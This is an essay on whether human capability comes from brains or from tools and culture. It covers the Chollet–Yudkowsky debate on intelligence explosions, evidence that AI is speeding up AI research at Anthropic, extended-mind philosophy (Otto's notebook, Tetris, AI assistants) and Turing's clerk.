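Yudkowsky compared the role of other people in brain development with the role of light in the development of eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in an animal raised without light, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. Evolution can rely on anything that is always present. Light and other people were always present, so human brains may need company to develop properly even if much of the machinery for reasoning is innate.

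His reply undermines Chollet's inference, though it doesn't show how much of the machinery is innate. Cases of feral children can't show that either, because the children went without affection, conversation and often proper food as well as schooling, and nobody knows what any of them would have been like with an ordinary childhood. At most, these cases suggest that a human brain needs other people to develop normally. They provide little evidence about what a better brain would do with the same upbringing.

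Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Human Go masters learn from old games and from other masters, and even the most talented person couldn't reinvent the art alone and then beat professionals. The original AlphaGo also started from records of human games. Without any such records, AlphaGo Zero played against itself for three days and reached a level far above any human. If a program could do without everything people had learned about Go, he asked, why couldn't a more general one do without everything they have learned about reasoning and science?

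AlphaGo Zero could teach itself Go partly because the game has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games without waiting for the outside world. A program can't learn whether a drug works by playing against itself. Yudkowsky noted that human civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since we did not learn from aliens. But that took many thousands of years and a great deal of contact with physical reality. The most general AI systems so far have also started from human writing, rather than from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero shows that accumulated human knowledge can be unnecessary in one field, but not how many other fields are like it.

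### Exceptional people and chimpanzees

Chollet also argued that if the brain mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but they don't. He wrote that a clever human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably accomplish no more than a smart person does.

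Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky himself responded that people are all built to nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and he could not have had a complex mental ability that the rest of the species lacked. Suppose such an ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each gene. Only about one person in a thousand (0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024) would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal before they can evolve further.

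The range of human talent is a poor guide to what other minds could do. As Yudkowsky puts it, the fact that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't mean that no human can reach the Moon. Chollet's argument fails because, before humans existed, it would have implied that no ape could ever be much more capable than a chimpanzee.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports less than Yudkowsky sometimes claims, though, because modern people have a vast inheritance of tools and knowledge as well as different brains. Gloor conceded that a lone human and a lone chimpanzee look much more alike. But he was confident that chimpanzee children wouldn't get very far even if society did its best for them, a guess that psychologists have partly tested by raising apes in human homes. If he is right, human power requires a human brain. But that brain may still have achieved little until culture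 had accumulated, and a new kind of mind might face a similar wait.

Chollet's central argument is that because minds depend on civilisation, a better mind would gain little. The premise is well supported, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A better mind would have the same civilisation to draw on and could make more of it, just as a better violinist can make better music with the same violin.

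### One champion against thousands

Chollet had a further reason to doubt that one machine could outdo civilisation. He argued that no single human could build an AI greater than himself, and that a superhuman AI could not build one greater than itself either. In his view, only civilisation could do this, with its billions of brains and centuries of stored work.

Yudkowsky answered that single systems have already beaten humanity's combined efforts at particular tasks, as Deep Blue did at chess. He also described a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech carries so little information between them.

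Kasparov's win is fair evidence about committees, though it was only one game, but it is much weaker evidence about civilisation. He had studied other people's games all his life, and he and his opponents drew on the same chess literature. Thousands of people thinking about one position for a few months are also quite different from generations of people who correct and extend one another's work. The game shows that a strong mind can beat many weaker ones with the same inherited knowledge, but not how well Kasparov would have played without that knowledge.

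Chollet went furthest when he wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but got no extra laboratory experiments. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times faster instead of 1,000, but surely it would not stay the same. But he thought that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times as fast would probably make progress at most 5 times faster.

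### What happened when AI began to do AI research

Nobody could test these guesses in 2017. AI companies have since begun to hand much of their own research to AI systems, which is a rough version of Yudkowsky's experiment.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models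 did not explain the change.

This counts against Chollet in two ways. First, it challenges his claim that civilisation improves its problem-solving at a roughly linear pace, for which he gave physics, mathematics and medicine as examples. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy, and added that every new human has to learn everything from scratch. Neither could settle the matter, since there is no unit for progress in physics. Benchmarks at least give AI research a rough scale, and a pace that doubles is not linear. Second, if adding artificial thinking speeds up AI research, a shortage of thinking must have been holding it back.

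But it takes a lot of thinking to produce a modest gain. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. For overall progress to double, improvement in algorithms has to go about 2 to 3 times as fast.
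2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power stays the same, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of labour. The company then needs 2² to 3² times as much labour, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so after several months at the faster pace the figure is perhaps 10.

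Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra says it is more as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day outside than as if each had nine new colleagues, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Kasparov.

A related formula from Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, provides a check on Yudkowsky's guesses. It treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. With a thousand times the labour and no extra compute, progress would be about 45 times faster, close to Yudkowsky's 50. With a thousand times the compute and no extra labour, it would be about 22 times faster, far more than the 5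 he allowed. The formula is unreliable over so wide a range, but it suggests that he was about right to think brains were a bottleneck and too quick to play down compute as another.

Tadepalli reasons that when AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. If it did so in proportion to the productivity gain, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. But extra computing power is of little use unless someone has ideas to test, and in this case much of the reason for buying it was that AI had supplied more ideas. AI's share therefore depends on whether one counts the purchase as an effect of AI or as a separate cause.

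The estimate of a doubled pace is also uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Figures for computer code deserve even more caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

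An intelligence explosion would require more than a faster pace. Each improvement would have to make the next one easier by more than the growing difficulty of research makes it harder. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculated in September that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but said he might be wrong and asked for better data. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens his reading of the trend more than his argument about diminishing returns. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

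Chollet has revised some of his views about AI since 2017. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's test of unfamiliar puzzles. Earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. But he was talking about how well one model adapted to new tasks, and someone can accept that and still believe that bottlenecks would stop an intelligence explosion.

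### AI as stored culture

In both debates, AI appears as a new mind that has to enter human culture. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans rejected that picture in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which *Science* published in 2025. They argued that large models are better understood as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and so belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents.

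A language model has much of humanity's written knowledge from the start, which answers part of Baumann's question about access. This also helps explain why the models became so broadly useful without an AlphaGo Zero for science. But the origin of an ability doesn't determine what its owner can do with it. A lawyer's expertise also consists largely of what other people have written and taught her, yet nobody concludes that she merely stores information. If a model can plan experiments, run them and use the results to choose the next ones, it is doing things that print and markets never did.

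Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. At Anthropic in 2026, the self that improved was the company, including its engineers, chips and models. Chollet could fairly call that civilisation improving its tools, as he said it always had. That description may not fit for long. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. The models would still depend on chip factories and power stations run by other people, but people would no longer choose most of the experiments.

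## Whether a tool can be part of the mind that uses it

When Chollet wrote "We are our tools", he mostly meant that people depend heavily on them. Nineteen years earlier, in *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had defended a more literal claim, that a person's mind can include objects outside the body, such as a notebook. Clark's name came first because he believed this more firmly than Chalmers did. If they are right, some tools belong on both sides of the debate, because they are part of the individual mind as well as its surroundings.

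### Turning shapes in Tetris

Suppose someone has to judge whether shapes on a screen would fit into sockets. She could rotate each shape in her head, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, one day, use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, since it does the same job as mental rotation. The computer also does that job, and differs from the implant mainly in being outside her skull. Clark and Chalmers point out that excluding the computer for that reason assumes the very point in dispute.

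They generalized this into what philosophers call the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call part of her thinking had it been done in her head.

In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall down the screen and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) found that players turned the pieces more than they needed to. A piece with four orientations needs one and a half turns on average to reach its final position, and players averaged more. They sometimes turned a piece before it had fully come into view, most often when the visible part could have belonged to more than one kind of piece. The turn revealed the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic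 actions, physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking quicker, easier or more reliable.

Kirsh and Maglio also estimated that turning a piece by 90 degrees takes as little as 100 milliseconds on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button, but 800 to 1,200 in the head. The mental rotation figure comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether pairs of shapes matched, and it is probably too high. The reaction times in their graph, for shapes rotated 0 to 180 degrees apart, all lie between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds. Players must have spent much of that time looking at the shapes and pressing a key, because they needed it even when there was nothing to turn. If the rest rises steadily with the angle, as Kirsh and Maglio report, mental rotation takes at most about 350 milliseconds per 90 degrees, which is hardly slower than using the button. The button may still save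 effort, since the player doesn't have to hold an image in mind. The parity principle doesn't depend on these timings, because it requires only that the button do the same job as mental rotation.

Practice makes a bigger difference. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, logged the games of 59 players, from near-beginners to tournament winners. They counted moves that could not have been needed to place the piece, such as pushing it to a wall and back or turning it past all its orientations. By the looser measures, these moves became more common as beginners improved, but they almost disappeared among the best players. One man who scored over a million points turned only one of his 1,281 pieces too far. The study probably missed some epistemic actions, since a turn that helps a player think may also bring the piece closer to where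 it belongs. This version of the game also showed each piece in full from the start, so nobody had to turn one to see it. Even so, the results suggest that good players come to do in their heads what weaker players do partly on the screen.

### Otto and Inga

The argument about rotation leaves open whether beliefs are in the head, so Clark and Chalmers described two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

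The obvious alternative is that, until he looked it up, Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this would complicate the explanation of nearly everything he does. We don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory, and Otto relies on his notebook just as routinely. They also imagine a twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's, but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men had different beliefs. This adds little to the argument, since an opponent can say that the twins had the same beliefs until they read different addresses.

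Clark and Chalmers did not think that every written record counts. Otto's notebook has four features that make the case a clear one:

1. When the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

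They were unsure about the last of these, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

Clark and Chalmers also considered the idea that the real mind is whatever a person can take anywhere, which they called the "Naked Mind". This is close to what cognitive capacity means in the debate over tools. They agreed that this portable package is interesting in its own right, but thought its reliability was what mattered. A calculator that someone always carries can be as reliable as her brain, which also stops working properly when she is asleep or drunk. That is a fair reply to anyone who says a mind must be portable. But an examiner can confiscate a calculator and a friend can borrow it, so it is still useful to ask what its owner can do without it.

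### The pencil and the mathematician

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) accepted that thinking could extend beyond the brain but argued that nobody had shown that it does. They later summed up their complaint in a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, where the joke appears, accuses Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. The nerves that control a muscle interact closely with it but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa argue that to decide whether a notebook is part of a mind, we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve meaning that does not come from convention. Otto's notebook contains only words. The word "dog" means what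 it does because English speakers use it that way, whereas a thought about a dog doesn't seem to need any such agreement.

Clark replies that the pencil's inability to think doesn't settle whether it can be part of something that thinks. A single cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think that it sees a spiral, but it is part of a system that sees one. He also imagines Martians who store pictures of pages they have seen and read them later in their heads. We would surely count those pictures as part of a Martian's memory, although the words in them have only conventional meanings.

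This answers the joke, and the Martian example counts against a rule that every part of a mind must have meaning of its own. The example of the nerves is still unanswered, because Clark agrees that a close connection does not always make one thing part of another. He and Chalmers used the features of Otto's case to identify the right kind of connection, and critics asked why those features matter. Biempica (2026) complains in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* that the theory still struggles to tell real parts of a thinking system from background conditions that merely affect it.

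One test, from the philosophy of science, is called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a thing is part of a process if interfering with the thing changes the process and changing the process changes the thing. Otto's notebook passes, because Otto gets lost if someone smudges a page, and the notebook changes when he learns a new address. But a tennis player's opponent also passes, and nobody thinks the opponent is part of her mind. So the test needs further conditions, which reopens the argument about what those conditions should be.

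Adams and Aizawa also argued that tools process information differently from brains. They wrote that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while consumer electronics can't. Phones can now do the first two, and some cars drive themselves. These machines may still work quite differently from brains, but one can no longer infer this simply from what they fail to do.

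### How much like a memory it has to be

Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, describes the same facts more cautiously. On his view, which he calls embedded cognition, thinking depends very heavily on things outside the body, but those things are not part of the mind. He points out that nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion.

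Rupert thinks we should prefer embedded cognition if both views explain people's behaviour equally well, because it requires fewer changes to what we already believe. He also argues that it explains memory better. Psychologists have asked people to learn a list of married couples and then told them that everyone has divorced and remarried. If John was with Sally and is now with Mary, people take longer to learn the new pair than they would with entirely new names, because the old pair interferes. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this problem. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence linking them than if they read one, but making up a sentence does not make it easier to look up in a notebook.

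Rupert did not test people with notebooks, but it is hard to imagine such a test turning out differently. He also notes that someone who kept the record of a conversation on paper and leafed through it before each reply could hardly converse. The notebook and human memory are therefore different kinds of thing for most purposes in psychology.

Defenders can answer that these are quirks of *human* memory. A Martian who never confused John's first wife with his second would still remember things. But Mark Sprevak argued in *Extended cognition and functionalism* (2009) that if our idea of memory is loose enough to cover any conceivable Martian, it should also cover one who seldom consults its memory, retrieves things slowly, or hatched with information it has never consciously accepted. The features of Otto's case would then no longer be required, and someone who walks into a library would already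 believe what is in the books.

Sprevak considered this absurd and blamed functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* lists the problem among the standard objections as "cognitive bloat". Clark and Chalmers had tried to prevent it by saying that the notion of belief applies less clearly as cases become less like Otto's. That is a sensible way to treat borderline cases, but it doesn't explain why likeness to Otto should be the standard. The details that Rupert describes would exclude the notebook, but if we ignore them we seem to let in the library as well, and nobody has given a convincing reason for drawing the line between the two.

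Kim Sterelny thought the search for such a line was a distraction. In *Minds: extended or scaffolded?* (2010), he compared thinking with digestion. People have cooked for so long that they could hardly live on raw food, but nobody regards a soup pot as part of the digestive system. He described minds as scaffolded, meaning that people build surroundings that support their thinking and pass these surroundings on to their children. Otto's notebook is an unusual case because it is personal and he trusts it completely. Most of the support that matters, such as maps, number systems and libraries, serves many people at once, and it would be odd to call a shared map part of each user's mind.

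Sterelny's description fits the history of human power better, because few of the things that transformed it were private in the way a notebook is. Someone who adopts his description can also accept everything Chollet wrote about our dependence on tools without accepting that we *are* our tools.

### Tools that do what brains can't

Clark gives another reason for caring about tools that hardly depends on their resembling parts of the brain. In a passage quoted in *Enacting Media*, he writes that external structures work to "complement our individual cognitive profiles". Philosophers who start from this idea are often called the second wave of the extended mind. They hold that a tool can become part of a person's thinking because the two work so closely together, whether or not the tool does anything a brain could do.

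On this view, the difference Rupert points to between notebooks and memory is a reason to use a notebook. Someone planning a wedding writes the guest list down because a notebook doesn't mix up old couples and new ones. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, add that the parity argument fails when a tool gives people an ability that no brain has, because there is nothing in the head to compare it with. Many of the tools that matter most to the debate about human power give people such abilities.

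But if resemblance no longer counts, whether a tool is part of the mind depends entirely on how closely person and tool work together, and the objection about nerves and muscles fully applies again. Second-wave theorists have not agreed on an answer. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, some think a tool is part of someone's mind because of its role, while others think it is because of how the person handles it with her body.

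### More intelligent or only better informed

Even if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, it does little for his general intelligence. If he finds the museum closed, he has to work out what to do with his afternoon. The notebook may list other museums, but he has to weigh them up himself. It gives him back some of the memory that Inga already has, so "better informed" is about right.

That is true of notebooks of addresses, but not of everything outside the head. A mathematician with pencil and paper can follow a much longer calculation than she could hold in mind, so the paper changes which problems she can solve as well as what she knows. What a tool does therefore matters more than whether it is part of the mind. A library could improve its readers' reasoning more than Otto's notebook improves his, even if the library is not part of any reader's mind.

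Calling the notebook part of Otto's mind also doesn't change what he can do. If power is capacity multiplied by leverage, this only moves the notebook from leverage to capacity, and the product stays the same. He still loses the same abilities if he misplaces it. So the thesis can't show that tools contribute more to human achievement than brains do. It matters more for ethics. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, and stealing Otto's notebook does seem worse than stealing his umbrella.

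The thesis might also affect who deserves credit for an achievement. Wheeler explains that many philosophers think a person knows something only if she deserves credit for reaching the truth through her own cognitive abilities, which they usually assume are in her head. Duncan Pritchard questioned this assumption in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis* (2010). He argued that a process counts as a person's own ability when it is properly integrated into her cognitive character, the settled skills and habits by which she forms beliefs.

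In an older thought experiment by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly gives a man called Truetemp an implant that measures the temperature and makes him believe the correct reading. The process takes place in his head and his beliefs are always right, but he has no idea where they come from or why he should trust them, so it is hard to give him any credit for being right. Otto deserves more credit, because he wrote the entries himself, keeps them in order and has good reason to rely on them. If that is correct, being inside the skull is neither necessary nor sufficient for an ability to be one's own.

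Pritchard's condition is in tension with one feature of Otto's case. Clark and Chalmers wanted Otto to automatically accept what he reads, but Truetemp automatically accepts his implant's readings too. The two ideas are compatible only if a person trusts the tool by default but would notice when something was wrong. Most people treat their own memory this way. They don't check every recollection, but someone who clearly remembers leaving her keys on the table will doubt that memory when the table is empty.

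Pritchard was writing about knowledge, so his idea has to be extended somewhat to cover intelligence. If a student asks an AI system for a proof and copies it out, she may learn that the theorem is true, but finding the proof was not her achievement. If she proposes an approach, spots a gap in the reply and repairs it, some of the achievement is hers. *Artificial intelligence and human enhancement* considers the possibility that AI gives its users "a kind of artificial intelligence", which would let them behave as if their natural intelligence had grown. That description fits the student who copies the proof quite well, but it is less fair to the one who repairs it.

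### Phones, search engines and AI assistants

The features of Otto's notebook give a rough way to compare newer tools. The entries below describe typical use, which varies a good deal from person to person.

| | Routinely consulted | Easy to reach | Accepted automatically | Accepted in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses saved on a phone | Yes | Yes, until the battery dies | Yes | Usually |
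| Search engine | Often | Yes, with a connection | Sometimes, unwisely | No |
| AI assistant | By some people | Yes, with a connection | Sometimes, unwisely | Only what the user told it |

Saved addresses qualify as beliefs almost as well as the entries in Otto's notebook. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* reports that Chalmers himself compared people's reliance on iPhones to Otto's on his notebook, and that the psychologist Daniel Wegner made a similar claim about the internet, though its author is sceptical of both. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail several of their conditions, except for someone unusually trusting and reliant on computers. Such people are no longer unusual, but a search engine still mostly returns things its user has never seen before, and it would be strange to say that she already believed them.

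Clark is more hopeful about AI that adapts to one person. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core", and that people will get used to this idea as they extend their minds with personalised AI. In his 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he argues that generative AI continues an old habit, because people have always built thinking systems out of brains and other things. He adds that people will have to get better at judging what to trust and when.

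That is good advice, and it shows how much an AI assistant differs from Otto's notebook. Otto doesn't have to judge his entries when he reads them because he wrote them. An assistant composes new sentences, some of which are false, and a user who accepted them all automatically would meet the original condition by being careless. Access to an assistant is also less secure. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds with online services become vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack makes those services unavailable.

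Some philosophers think generative AI needs its own category. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes one between intention and extension, with writing and drawing as its main examples. A writer who accepts a suggested ending to her sentence may not have known what she was going to say. In that case the program, unlike Otto's notebook, has helped to form her intention rather than just store it or carry it out.

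Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe more exactly when AI extends its user. They define a cognitive extender as something external that is coupled to a person and improves her thinking, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is absent. Sometimes its absence leaves her worse off than before she used it, because she has lost skills she once had. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, and A + E for a person and a system that work together as a team.

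Translation illustrates the difference between outsourcing a task, internalising it and being extended by a tool. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has outsourced the work. If she studies the result and learns to produce such phrases herself, she has internalised it and can then manage without the program. She is extended only if she works through the text with the program, leaving it the easy sentences, translating the hard ones herself and correcting what makes no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the two together to translate much better than either could alone, at least if she knows a little of both languages.

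They call the tool's lack of autonomy crucial, since otherwise the tool and its user would be collaborating. This limits the idea, suggested by the analogy with vehicles, that whatever AI can do becomes a human ability. The more of a task an AI system can plan and finish without its user, the less reason there is to call the result the work of her extended mind. AI agents do not extend the mind of a chief executive who only reads a summary of their work. Autonomy can disqualify a tool even though much of what goes on in a brain also happens without its owner's direction. Those brain processes have no separate assignment to complete, whereas an agent can carry on with its task after the user has forgotten she set it.

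The two researchers also ask whether university examinations, job interviews and IQ tests should allow extenders. If a phone were literally part of a candidate's mind, taking it away would be a little like testing her with part of her brain switched off. An employer could still reasonably want to know what she can do without it, perhaps because the job involves long periods underground. The extended mind thesis may help us decide whether a test is fair, but it still makes sense to ask both what she can do with the phone and what she can do without it.

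### Whether an AI system can extend itself

Smart and Clowes (2026), in *Building AGI One Word at a Time*, apply the idea to machines. They describe a possible AGI that specialises in one cognitive task, building combinations of itself and outside resources that can do the others. Most people instead imagine AGI as a self-contained system that can do many things in its "head".

They think language models already work partly like this. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use them to reach an answer it would probably miss without them. If it lacks a fact, it can write a query for a search engine. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they process text in chunks larger than single letters, but a model can write a short program that counts correctly.

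These cases differ a good deal from Otto's. Written-out reasoning is always available to the model and shapes every later step, so it does well on the features that concern use. It is harder to say that it lies outside the model. Smart and Clowes treat the neural network as the inside and its written output as the outside, but one could just as well draw the boundary around the whole running program, which would make the intermediate steps ordinary thinking. The parity principle relies on comparing an outside process with one in the head, so it gives little guidance about a model, which has no head.

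Search results are clearly outside the model's mind, for the same reasons that a person's search results are outside the person's mind. The model has not accepted them before, and it shouldn't rely on them automatically.

The closest match to Otto is an AI agent that starts each session with no record of earlier ones except a file of notes it wrote for itself. It reads the file first, has immediate access to every line and usually trusts the contents. No one knows whether it consciously accepted the notes when it wrote them, but Clark and Chalmers were willing to drop that requirement. If a developer edited the file between sessions, the agent would act on the altered notes, just as Otto's twin goes to 51st Street because his notebook gives that address for the museum.

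Even so, Otto plainly has beliefs, and the argument about him is about where some of them are. People disagree about whether an AI system has any beliefs at all. Adams and Aizawa would ask whether anything in the network has meaning of its own, or whether all of its meaning depends on human convention. If all of it does, the notes could be part of an extended computation without being part of a mind. This hardly matters for judging what the agent can do, since the file helps it just as much either way.

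The letter-counting program is more relevant to intelligence. Smart and Clowes say it hardly seems right to call a model incapable of counting letters when it can write a program that does so. They are clearly correct in the sense that the model brings about the right answer. The model also did more than an air passenger does to reach Lisbon, because it recognised the kind of problem and designed a program to solve it. That skill belongs to the network, even though the interpreter running the code does the counting.

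On this account, a system gets much of its breadth from outside but needs an inner ability to find and combine what is there. Two models with the same search engine and interpreter could therefore differ greatly in how general they are. Gloor said much the same to Baumann about minds and tools. Smart and Clowes suspect that this inner ability is also one reason larger models do better. GPT-4 reportedly has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and some of the benefit may come from looking things up at the right times.

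## What pen and paper add, in the theory of computation

The theory of computation describes exactly what pencil and paper add to a mathematician's mind. It began with a description of a person writing on paper. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked what someone can calculate by following fixed rules.

### Turing's clerk

Turing imagined a clerk writing symbols on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, and then simplified the paper to a single strip of squares, or tape. At any moment the clerk sees only a few squares and is in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The symbols he sees and his state of mind determine what he does next. He can change a symbol, move a little way along the tape and enter a different state of mind.

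Turing defended these limits by pointing to how people read. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so the clerk has to compare them figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. He also argued that if there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. He thought a finite number was enough, because the clerk can write more symbols on the tape instead of entering a more complicated state of mind.

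Turing even found a way to do without states of mind. Suppose the clerk does one step at a sitting and then forgets all about the job. He can still finish it if he leaves himself a note each time explaining how to go on. He depends on his notes even more than Otto does on his notebook.

A machine that works like the clerk is now called a Turing machine. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can compute whatever any other can if its tape begins with a description of that other machine. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

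### Checking brackets

The string (()()) is balanced, because its brackets can all be paired, each opening bracket with a later closing one. The string )( is not. A device with four states and no paper, reading such strings from left to right, must be in the same state at least twice among five points: before it starts, and after one, two, three and four opening brackets. Suppose it is in the same state after one bracket as after four. If four closing brackets follow, it gives the same result for ()))) and (((()))), although only the second is balanced. A device with a million states makes the same kind of mistake when the brackets are nested more deeply.

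A clerk who can write on the string needs only three states of mind:

1. Move right to the first closing bracket that is not crossed out, cross it out and go to state 2. If there is none, go to state 3.
2. Move left to the nearest opening bracket that is not crossed out, cross it out and go back to state 1. If there is none, the string is unbalanced.
3. Move left through the whole string. If any opening bracket is not crossed out, the string is unbalanced. Otherwise it is balanced.

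This works at any depth, but it is slow. For 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, the clerk makes about half a million moves, because he walks back and forth between matching brackets. A device with 502 states could keep count internally and finish in 1,000 steps, as long as the nesting never went deeper than 500.

So the example is about memory, and the mathematics is the same whether the memory is inside the device or outside it. The example still gives some support to the claim that human generality lies in tools, because brains are finite, and a person who runs out of memory can't grow more but can buy another notebook. But the paper contributes only storage, while all three rules are in the clerk.

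### Whether brains are Turing machines

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people are highly specialised and only feel general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines".

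LeCun granted that a brain with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but maintained that people are still specialised under real limits on time and memory.

Pen and paper matter more here than either Hassabis or LeCun suggested. A brain alone is like the clerk without his tape, so the generality Hassabis describes belongs, strictly speaking, to a person who can write things down. Paper doesn't resolve LeCun's complaint that people are terrible at chess because they can't remember enough of the possible lines of play. With enough paper, a patient player could run a chess program by hand. But if the program examines a million positions a second and she needs a minute for each, one second of its work would take her almost two years without sleep.

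Hassabis also said it was amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is a better argument than the one about Turing machines, because people did these things with limited time and memory. But getting from hunting to the 747 took many generations, so Chollet could credit the aeroplane to civilisation rather than to individual minds.

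Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that people call themselves general because an ordinary adult can do many different things and because humans can train for almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. It calls both reasons circular, since people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it. In its view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and they hardly notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him easily is not particularly difficult.

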